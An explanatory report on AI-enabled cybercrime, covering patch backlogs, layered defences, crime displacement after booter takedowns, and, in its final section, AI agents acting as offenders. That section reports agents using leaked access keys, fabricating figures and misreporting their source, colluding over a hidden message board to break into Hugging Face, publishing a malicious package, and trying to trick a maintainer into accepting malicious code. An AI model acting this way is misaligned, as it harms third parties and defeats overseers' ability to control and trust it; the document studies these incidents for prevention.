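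Microsoft has far more staff, and it has kept producing fixes. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than the total for 2020, the previous record year, as Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. September's batch of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly load. Much of the burden now falls on Microsoft's customers, whose security teams often have to test each update before they install it. They can start with the flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws, though a flaw is added only after somebody has exploited it. CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to the list in 2026, while Microsoft had already fixed over 4,000 that year.

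Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, are further behind. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to look for flaws in important software, and a public ledger tracks those it finds in open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger, which found that by 2 November maintainers had fixed 217 of the flaws and received reports of 4,866 more. The number marked as fixed had grown by only 15 since early September, according to VulnCheck.

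Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that this total includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can also be compared over time.

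| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled while the backlog tripled, so Anthropic and its critics can each cite a figure that supports their view. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day and received about 21 new reports a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

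The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Poireault reports that curl's maintainers examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Severity ratings also run high. In an analysis cited by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers put the share at 51.3%. But maintainers still have to check a report to learn that it is a false alarm, and dismissing one can take hours.

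A backlog of secret flaws is dangerous if other people can find them. VulnCheck warned in September that others would find many of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. By November the number marked as duplicates had risen from two to 1,670. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own results, but if honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can probably find some of them too.

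The software figures don't measure how well moderators and fraud desks are coping. Their problem is somewhat different because most of their extra work would come from the attacks themselves. In the worked example of attacker profits, a tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt led to about 46 times as many attempts. A fraud desk that previously had just enough time to review every case could then review only about one in 46. Better filtering could help, but Gressel and colleagues found that three popular content filters flagged none of their romance-baiting conversations. In the early weeks of this fraud, nearly all the messages are friendly and look harmless one at a time.

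### Whether extra layers can keep up

Defenders can do more than work faster. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, argues that a small number of extra defences can make up for an enormous increase in attacks. Suppose every attack has to get through $n$ layers, such as a password, a firewall and software that looks for unusual activity. Each layer fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, so a single attack gets through all of them with probability $p^n$. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent attacks succeeds is

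$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N.$$

In Lohn's example $p = 0.43$, so each layer is poor and fails nearly half the time. Ten such layers still hold the chance of any breach to about 0.001 against five attacks. Against five million attacks they would be hopeless, because about 1,080 would get through. When $L$ is small it is close to $Np^n$, and solving for $n$ gives the number of layers needed to bring the chance back down to 0.001:

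$$n \approx \frac{\ln(N/L)}{\ln(1/p)} = \frac{\ln(5{,}000{,}000/0.001)}{\ln(1/0.43)} \approx 26.5.$$

So 27 layers protect against five million attacks about as well as ten layers do against five. Each tenfold increase in attacks requires fewer than three more layers. The defender could instead keep the ten layers and improve them until each fails only 11% of the time.

This is the best reason to think cheap attacks need not overwhelm a well-defended organisation. It applies less to a person protected only by a password and a second check at login. Even a large organisation would struggle to run 27 layers, since defences slow ordinary work, as Lohn acknowledges.

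The result also depends heavily on the layers failing independently, but they may use the same software, come from the same supplier or open to the same administrator's password. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) describes how a single design fault can make every copy of a program fail under the same conditions. In the SolarWinds attack, one intrusion directly affected 18,000 companies. If just one attack in a million finds a way around all the layers at once, five million attacks would have more than a 99% chance of at least one success, and adding layers would not help.

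Skilled attackers also make the layers less independent, because someone who can beat one layer is more likely than average to beat the next. If just five of the five million attacks came from people who could get through each layer 90% of the time, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of those five got through all 27 layers.

Attacks can resemble each other too, which helps defenders. Lohn notes that today's mass attacks on any one target tend to all succeed or all fail because they are copies of each other. Millions of agents running the same AI model might also try much the same things, and would then amount to far fewer independent attacks.

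The formula assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures, so Lohn also considers attackers who do learn. In this version a layer stays open once an attacker has beaten it. Getting through all the layers then takes an average of only

$$\frac{n(1-p)}{p}$$

failed attempts, which is about 36 for 27 layers with $p = 0.43$. Layers that could hold off five million unthinking attacks would barely slow down one attacker who learns, unless somebody notices. If each attempt carries a 5% chance of detection, this attacker gets through unnoticed about 16% of the time.

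Stronger layers protect much better. Lohn gives an example with 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, again with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. The chance that any of 100,000 learning attackers gets through is then under 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in 100 million, but halving the rate makes a breach almost certain. The example also assumes that defenders repair every broken layer whenever they detect an attacker. A security team that misses half of what it used to catch, or that can't keep up with repairs, would lose most of this protection.

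Defenders can also slow attackers down on purpose. Lohn mentions human approval for risky actions, limits on transfer speeds and account lock-outs. These measures remain largely effective when attacks take less effort, because a compulsory one-day wait takes a day however good the attacker's AI is.

### AI companies as guardians

Someone who uses a hosted AI model to commit a crime does so on the AI company's computers. The company can monitor use, ban accounts and train the model to refuse to help. It is unusually well placed as a guardian because it can see every instruction the offender gives its model, whereas a neighbour may see a burglar for only a few seconds.

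After a refusal, the offender has to ask in another way. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls such guardrails "modestly effective" for hosted models and describes a continuing arms race. Monitoring adds a risk of exposure, and a banned offender has to get a new account. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied show that Anthropic catches some of the misuse, but they don't show how much it misses or how many of the banned users came back. Detection can also come too late, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, where the attackers broke into a handful of organisations before they were detected.

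Companies can also check who their customers are. In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised access to its bug-hunting models into three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. If the upper tiers require proof of identity, they add an obstacle that AI can't easily overcome.

These measures work best when the request itself looks harmful, but a scammer only has to ask a model to be warm and interested in somebody. In tests by Gressel and colleagues, models from all the major companies readily posed as human and denied being AI, even when explicitly instructed to disclose that they were AI. Monitoring might work better than refusals here, since one customer running thousands of courtships looks suspicious even if each conversation seems innocent.

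Downloadable models limit what AI companies can prevent. Once someone runs a model on their own hardware, no company can watch what they do or close their account, and they can retrain the model to change its behaviour. Downloadable models are less capable than the best hosted ones, and the strongest of them need specialised hardware. But Rescorla says the best Chinese models, many of them downloadable, have in the past been only about six months to a year behind the leading models, and that some recent ones compete with the leaders on certain tasks. Rescorla concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical, and that policy should focus on limiting the damage.

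An AI company's refusals and bans can therefore keep a new capability away from many offenders for perhaps six months to a year. The delay helps only if defenders use it well. At about three patches a day, maintainers would fix between 600 and 1,200 of the 4,458 unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard before downloadable models caught up. They could protect people much better than one would expect from those numbers if they fixed the most dangerous flaws first, but they would need to know which flaws those were.

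### AI for defenders

Defenders could use the time better if AI did more of the repair work, but so far it has helped much more with finding flaws. By October 2026, Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had checked only about 6,000 of them. The company has said human capacity also limits how fast people can design and deploy patches.

Defenders cannot yet simply rely on AI to write fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved, and some of their patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Both models now have stronger successors, and the researchers chose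 hard cases, so the typical result today is probably better. But a patch that only appears to work may be worse than none, because the maintainer will treat the flaw as fixed.

AI can both write and review patches. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces fixes, researchers use AI to search for similar mistakes and for anything the fixes missed. He hopes that disclosing minor flaws publicly will bring that scrutiny before a release instead of after it.

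Careful checking also seems to get more flaws fixed. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller AI search for flaws, and it verifies each finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. The comparison is rough, because KIberblick is describing its own service and its 15 projects are easier to deal with than Anthropic's 680. Still, it suggests that companies with spare AI capacity should use more of it to check reports and less to produce them.

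The same applies to security teams that sort through alarms. Lohn suggests that if AI makes false alarms easy to investigate, defenders can make their alarms more sensitive. That would raise the detection rate, which matters a great deal in his model of attackers who learn. He offers this as a possibility and has not measured it.

Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may keep doing so for some time. Before the flood of 2026, the trend was mixed. *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) describes work by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain, which found that defence had improved substantially but the harm from attacks had not fallen to match. Healey's explanation is that rising costs drive out weaker attackers and leave "perhaps fewer but fiercer predators". If AI lowers those costs, the weaker attackers could return while the stronger ones remain.

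Defence can scale too, and Healey argued in his 2021 article that defenders should prefer measures that protect many systems at once, such as Windows Update. One repair to code that many programs share can protect all of them, just as one flaw can expose them all. Extra help, whether AI tools or paid colleagues, is therefore probably best given to the maintainers of widely used software. But a repair protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's count of 629 patched flaws covers fixes that maintainers have released, many of which users may not have installed yet.

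## What offenders do when a route is blocked

A software update or a closed account blocks one way of doing harm, but whether it prevents the harm depends on what the offender does next. A thief whose stolen password stops working may try another customer's, turn to a different fraud or give up. How often offenders give up should also help predict what happens when attacks become easier, because someone who is put off by a slight increase in difficulty might also respond to a slight decrease.

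### Displacement and its opposite

*Displacement* happens when offenders switch to another time, place, target, method or crime after one route closes. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, treats these as five separate types. For example, if an email company starts blocking suspicious logins, a thief with a list of stolen shop passwords might wait for a quieter hour, move to another email company, pick customers with weaker protection, talk a customer into reading out her login code, or stop breaking into accounts and set up a fake shop.

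When new offenders step in after an arrest, Guerette calls it replacement rather than displacement. The distinction is hard to make online, where researchers usually count attacks and can't see who is behind them.

The size of the effect is a simple ratio:

$$\text{displaced share} = \frac{\text{extra offences elsewhere}}{\text{offences prevented on the blocked route}}$$

In Guerette's example, an area has 100 fewer crimes after a police project and a comparison area has 50 more. Displacement offsets 50% of the reduction, so the project has still prevented 50 crimes. Even complete displacement can be an improvement, for instance if robbers turn to petty theft. Guerette calls this benign displacement, and he calls it malign if the crime becomes more serious or moves to more vulnerable victims.

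The ratio can also be negative. A *diffusion of benefits* is a fall in crime beyond the targets or places a measure was meant to protect. Burglars who hear about new alarms may not know which houses have them, and so avoid the whole neighbourhood.

### How often crime moves offline

The usual baseline is a review by Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They examined 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for example with locks or lighting, and leaves the offender's character alone. Many evaluations checked for more than one type of displacement. Guerette's guide gives the counts:

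| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, however small, not the share of crime that moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in 574 checks was "consistent with" displacement, and readers should treat the results as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers had usable data on the size of the effect from only 13 evaluations. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review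 of 43 studies of measures in larger areas, also found that displacement was not common.

This is good evidence against the belief that blocked crime always moves elsewhere, but it is less informative about online crime. Nearly half of the checks were for movement to other places, usually nearby, and only 49 were for a change of method. Most evaluations also had short follow-up periods and were not designed to detect displacement, so a burglar who switched to telephone fraud would have counted as a success for the intervention.

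Burglars also have reasons to give up that may not apply online. They have to learn a new street before they can judge its risks, and the effort may not be worthwhile, whereas an online offender may be able to move to the next target on a list. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target if something prevented an offence. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

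### Closing websites that sell attacks

The best evidence from online crime concerns *booters*, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Such an attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers need almost no technical skill. Many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters had already made this kind of attack cheap and easy, as AI may do for other kinds.

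In December 2022, the FBI and its British and Dutch partners seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. That was about half of the booters then operating. In May 2023 they seized 13 more addresses, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had also targeted in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). They logged visits to the police notice that replaced each site, compared four separate counts of attacks over two years, and read the booters' public chat channels. Some of the researchers had helped the police rank and test the booters, though the results don't make the operation look good.

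Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, in a median of 42 hours. The median time from registering a new address to having a working site fell from eight hours to two, which suggests operators got faster at the technical part, but the groups are too small for a reliable test.

Getting customers back was harder. The returning sites had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Attacks fell too, by 20 to 40% in the summary that Vu and colleagues give. The individual sources vary more than that. The last column below converts the coefficients of their statistical models, which allow for the season and the long-term trend:

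| Who counted the attacks | Per week before December's seizures | Per week after | Drop | Drop linked to the seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, a security company (the type of attack most common among booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| The booters themselves | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

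The effect lasted six weeks at most, and part of it may have been seasonal, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four sources had also shown a significant fall the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. The seizures in May had no significant effect on any of the counts.

Attacks recovered although the returning sites did not regain their visitors, so the recovery must have come from other sites. The two largest booters, which carried out more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both rounds but grew no faster than before. Vu and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to new small booters. Many customers already knew of alternatives, since at least a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited another one. Nobody can tell how many of the later attacks came from old customers who had moved and how many from new ones, so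 the total shows that demand survived but does not measure displacement in Guerette's sense.

An earlier and much smaller operation may have reduced attacks for longer. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter addresses and arrested three operators. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimated that attacks were 32% lower than expected for ten weeks. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Vu and colleagues' description, in which attacks recovered about equally fast after both operations.

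*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same 2018 operation using records from an internet exchange and two internet providers. It found an immediate drop in traffic to the badly configured servers that booters use to magnify their attacks, but no significant change in the number of attacks or in the traffic that reached victims. Collier and colleagues suggest that this study covered too few months to account for seasonal variation. That is plausible, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure of 32%.

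### Making booters harder to find and pay for

Some measures that left the booters running had longer effects. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 30% and stayed down for 13 weeks. Customers could still buy the same attacks at the same price, but they had to work harder to find a seller and could no longer compare sellers in one place. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018.

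Payment was another weak point. After PayPal shut down accounts linked to booters, only 11% of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. Buying Bitcoin is a minor nuisance for anyone determined to attack somebody, so the figure suggests that many customers were not very determined. Some of the other 89% may have found a booter that still took PayPal, though, rather than giving up.

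From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for the whole period, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. On an index that starts at 100 for both countries, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to -0.1 during the campaign, and the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks began to grow again a few months after the adverts stopped.

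This evidence comes from only one campaign in one country. A British court also sentenced a man connected with a large booter on 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began. Collier and colleagues link the sentencing to a fall of about 20% in British attacks, but the fall lasted only three weeks, so it can't explain six months without growth. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term effects.

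Collier and colleagues think the adverts, which made attacks no more expensive or difficult, worked by contradicting customers' common belief that booters were more or less legal. They infer that growth had come mainly from newcomers, since a warning in search results would reach people looking for their first booter more often than established customers. If so, the campaign reduced the number of people inclined to attack, and the people it deterred did not need another route because they had never started.

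### What the police have done since

Police now combine seizures with warnings. In April 2026, 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to booter users, closed 53 web addresses and made four arrests, according to a Europol statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that seized databases held details of more than three million user accounts. Europol described a new "prevention phase" that includes aiming search adverts at young people and removing more than 100 addresses from search results.

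No published study has yet measured the effect of these newer actions on attacks. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* reports that more than 100 addresses were seized in four years, but that booters have "continued to proliferate". One of them, NightmareStresser, lost an address in 2022 and was still operating in September 2026, when the department seized its site. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate that the service had more than 550,000 users.

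Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reports that the security company Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, though the strongest attacks set new records. We would expect this pattern if casual customers left and committed attackers stayed. But the period began more than three months before the April police action, and attackers also had larger networks of hijacked machines, which would explain the records even if the police action had no effect.

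Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary of work by Vu and colleagues, argues that it would be a win if booters became a niche service for committed criminals. There would probably be fewer attacks overall, but a hospital or government agency that committed criminals choose to target would benefit less.

### Payment cards and darknet markets

Booter operators can reopen a seized site under a new name within hours, but chip payment cards closed a route more permanently. British banks introduced the cards, with PINs, between 2003 and 2006, so a thief could no longer use a stolen card just by forging the signature. According to APACS, the payments industry's trade body at the time, annual losses on cards lost, stolen or intercepted in the post fell from about £187 million in 2004 to £64 million in 2008. Over the same period, losses on purchases made online, by phone or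 by post rose from about £151 million to £328 million.

At face value, criminals made up 144% of what they had lost. But the value of online shopping rose nearly twelvefold between 2000 and 2008, while fraud on remote purchases rose about four and a half times. A pound spent remotely may therefore have become less likely to end in fraud. Some of the increase in fraud was probably displacement, but these figures don't show how much, because opportunities for fraud were growing too.

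Counterfeit cards give clearer evidence that fraud moved. Losses on them rose from about £130 million in 2004 to £170 million in 2008, because criminals could still use copies of British cards in countries whose machines read only the magnetic strip. By 2010 these losses had fallen to about £48 million, after chip readers spread to more countries.

Darknet markets are websites that sell mainly illegal drugs and can be reached only through anonymity software. Their customers have a much stronger reason to look for another seller than a teenager annoyed about a game. In 2014, an international police action called Operation Onymous targeted several of these markets. According to research cited by Collier and colleagues, the operation reduced the number of active dealers, and to a smaller extent drug consumption, for about two months, but had no observable long-term effect on the trade.

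When police closed AlphaBay, then a leading market, in 2017, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa. Dutch police were secretly monitoring Hansa's server, so this displacement helped them. Britain's National Crime Agency later did something similar by setting up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

High-profile criminal sentences did not reliably frighten darknet users either. One study that Collier and colleagues cite found that market revenue appeared to rise after them, perhaps because the news coverage advertised the markets. In interviews and forum posts from a later study, some users said they had stopped or changed their habits after police crackdowns, and others said they had moved to another site.

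Drug markets recovered about two months after Operation Onymous, and booters recovered six to ten weeks after the main booter takedowns. Their customers want very different things, so the similar timing suggests that recovery speed depends less on how badly customers want to offend than on how long sellers take to open new shops and customers take to find them.

### From blocked routes to cheaper attacks

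If blocked offenders mostly give up, offending depends on how much effort it takes, and easier attacks should bring in more offenders. If they all move elsewhere, the limit on offending may be the number of people inclined to attack. Easier attacks would then mainly let the same people do more.

The argument is attractive because police have blocked many routes and researchers have measured the results, while nobody has a long record of attacks that AI has made cheaper. But it leaves out how much harder the alternative is. Suppose each person attacks whenever an attack is worth more to them than it costs, counting time and trouble as part of the cost. Let $N(x)$ be the number of people to whom an attack is worth more than $x$. If the cheapest route costs $c$, the police close it, and the next cheapest costs $c'$, then

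$$\text{displaced share} = \frac{N(c')}{N(c)}.$$

When offenders have an equally good substitute, $c'$ is nearly the same as $c$, and almost all of them switch to it, even if most would have quit had $c$ doubled.

Suppose 100 people use a booter that costs each of them $20 a month. Police close it, and 95 move to a rival. Assume also that a given percentage change in cost always has the same proportional effect on the number of users, so that

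$$N(x) = 100\left(\frac{x}{20}\right)^{-\varepsilon},$$

where a larger $\varepsilon$ means that people are more sensitive to cost. If the rival costs $22, including the trouble of finding it, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(100/95)}{\ln(22/20)} \approx 0.54.$$

At that sensitivity, a tenfold fall in cost to $2 would raise the number of users from 100 to about 345. But if the rival costs $40 and 95 people still move, $\varepsilon$ is only about 0.07, and the same fall in cost would raise the number to about 119. A displaced share of 95% is therefore consistent with the number of offenders more than tripling or growing by only about a fifth.

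The fast recovery after the booter seizures is therefore weak evidence that customers don't care about effort, because they could usually find another booter by searching. The HackForums closure and the PayPal ban are more informative because each made many booters harder to find or pay, so switching to a rival helped less. The HackForums closure had a longer effect than the seizures, and few customers got around the PayPal ban by switching to Bitcoin. Both suggest that many casual attackers are put off by a little extra effort.

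The formula also assumes that people respond to attacks becoming easier the same way they respond to attacks becoming harder. Blocking a route shows only how existing attackers respond. Easier attacks would draw in new people, and nobody has observed how they would behave. They may never have considered attacking anyone, or they may be close to doing it.

Making attacks harder may remove fewer offenders than making them easier by the same amount would have recruited, because people who have learned how to attack do not forget. The difference could also go the other way, because people who have left may not return when the obstacle is removed. Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, is an example. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that its use on three cryptocurrency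 networks fell by more than 90% within a month and did not recover after the Treasury partly lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Tornado Cash is an unusual case, because a mixing service hides each user among the others, so it becomes less useful as people leave. Many of its users were not criminals, and some may have moved to other services. Still, it shows that an obstacle's effect can last after the obstacle is removed. Making a route easier to use may have little effect by itself if nobody hears of the change or trusts the service.

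The criminologist Nick Tilley asks whether crime would rise if we removed all existing security measures. Almost everyone would say yes, which is enough to reject the extreme view that the amount of crime depends only on people's inclination to offend. But that answer doesn't show how much crime would rise after a smaller change.

Booters provide some direct evidence of what happens when attacks become easier. Before they existed, someone who wanted to attack a website needed technical skill or a helpful friend. Police now hold data on more than three million booter accounts. Many people will have opened several accounts, and some never attacked anyone, so this is far from a count of offenders. But it is hard to believe that nearly as many people would have learned to carry out attacks themselves. The British advertising campaign also suggests that newcomers were driving the growth. For this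 kind of offence, where people act on impulse and think the harm is slight, making attacks easier probably brings in more offenders.

That conclusion may not extend to serious crime. The card fraudsters who took their copies abroad were making money, so they had more reason to persist. If attacks became easier, people like them would probably respond mainly by attacking more often, which fits the evidence that AI has so far helped existing criminals more than beginners. Total attacks could then rise steeply even without newcomers.

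Attack counts alone can't distinguish these two kinds of growth. Companies that detect misuse could help by publishing how many offenders they identify and how many attempts each one makes, even if only as estimates. If the number of offenders rose while attempts per offender stayed the same, that would suggest that the new offenders had previously found attacks too much trouble. A steady number of offenders making more attempts each would suggest that the number of offenders was still limited by how many people were inclined to attack.

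AI may also make displacement easier. An offender can use it to translate a fraud for another country or rewrite a program for another target, and an AI agent may try another route without being told to. In the formula, the cost of the alternative, $c'$, then moves closer to $c$, so closing a single route achieves less. Diffusion of benefits could also shrink, because it depends partly on offenders not knowing where the protection ends, and automated probing could make those limits easy to find. Measures that affect many routes at once, such as limits on payment, should remain more effective, because offenders can't avoid them by switching to another target or method.

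## When the AI agent is the offender

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model was training on a task that required finding county-level earnings figures. When the usual method failed, it searched for access keys that other people had leaked and logged in with one. It still got no data, so it made up nine values and reported that it had copied them from a chart. These were *unsanctioned actions*, meaning actions outside what the agent's task and its principals (the people and organisations it works for) allowed. Nobody had asked it to use a stranger's key or invent figures, so the agent acted as the offender without a human directing it to.

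### What makes an agent a likely offender

People disagree about whether AI systems have motives, but routine activity theory doesn't require an answer because it sets motives aside. For an agent, the "likely" in "likely offender" can mean how often it takes a forbidden route when one is open. Researchers can test this in much the same way they tested people with lost letters.

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, similarly treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how far a system interacts with its surroundings, acts independently and adapts. He prefers this to the standard philosophical view, which ties agency to beliefs and desires and would exclude machines. He also distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, people deliberately build agents for crime, and a person is still the likely offender. In the second, harm emerges unplanned among agents with legitimate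 purposes. The 2026 incidents are closer to the second, although some involved only one agent.

Campedelli doubts that theories of human crime will apply to machines. His doubt is mainly about theories in which people learn crime from friends and relatives, because software may have no guilt or empathy and can copy behaviour much faster than people. The doubt applies less to a theory about targets, guardians and settings. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 11 families of theory with the events of 2026 and found that theories of opportunity and control fitted best, while those that depend on emotion or social bonds fitted worst. Part of that advantage is automatic, though, because facts about offenders can't contradict a theory that assumes almost nothing about them.

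To explain when an agent is likely to offend, Lemieux and Abouzeid borrow from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal will often find an illegitimate way if the legitimate one is closed. Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin added in 1960 that the illegitimate way must also be available. Without knowing an agent's motives, an observer can therefore check whether it has a goal, whether a permitted route to that goal is blocked, and whether a forbidden one is open.

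The search for earnings figures had all three, as did three cases from May and June that the research laboratory Transluce found. In those cases, agents with ordinary data-gathering tasks tried to break into public data providers after normal requests had failed. One agent tried minutes after the provider blocked a download. None of the attempts succeeded.

Engineers have a simpler explanation for much of this, called *reward hacking*. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to get them by unintended means. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that reward hacking explains several of the incidents at least as well as their own account does. Their account is still useful because it suggests a different remedy. Developers can give agents tasks that are possible, or an approved way to give up on impossible ones.

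Their record contains 18 incidents, and they warn that it cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. They could include only cases that somebody had noticed and disclosed, and they have no matching cases in which a blocked agent stayed within the rules. Most of the incidents happened during training or testing, and some were simulations. The only one from public use was a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected an agent's code, and it is unclear how much of that the agent did on its own. Some departures from instructions were not harmful. In one safety experiment, a Claude agent declined to invent new kinds of AI misbehaviour, and later agents that read its notes also declined, which the researchers noticed three days later.

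The record is also much better evidence of what agents did than of why they did it. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the set-up. Six weeks later it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the exercise as a simulation.

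### The Hugging Face intrusion, role by role

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the largest and best documented of these incidents. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 later joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

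Many of the agents had no permitted way to succeed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

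The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. A thief who misjudged the reward this badly would lose time and money and might give up. The agents bore none of the costs, so they were not restrained by the need to make a profit, which rules out many human attacks.

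OpenAI was the *handler*, since it trained and supervised the agents. It had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve its monitors. People had also missed earlier signs. One OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but those in charge of responding to an outage in early July did not know about the message board.

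OpenAI was also the *place manager*, because it ran the test environment. The environment was permissive because agents could install software through an internal service with its own internet connection, and they used that service both to communicate and to get out. When OpenAI rebuilt it after the outage, the old messages disappeared. The agents had a new board by 8 July, which is an example of rapid displacement.

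Hugging Face was the *guardian* of its own systems. Its security software linked the first signals as an attack but did not rate the alert serious enough to call the staff on duty, so the guardian was present but not capable. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that all these positions were open at once. This was partly because OpenAI held two of them, so its misjudgement of the agents weakened both.

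The figures also show how much an agent's likelihood of offending can depend on its situation. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% took part in the attack. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined in. The board was probably not the only reason, since agents stuck on impossible exercises were more likely to look for it. Still, messages from other agents clearly mattered. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, paused, and then continued after another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

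### The one count that includes harmless runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is the only source in Lemieux and Abouzeid's record that counted the runs without incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, using seven models. In ten of the runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

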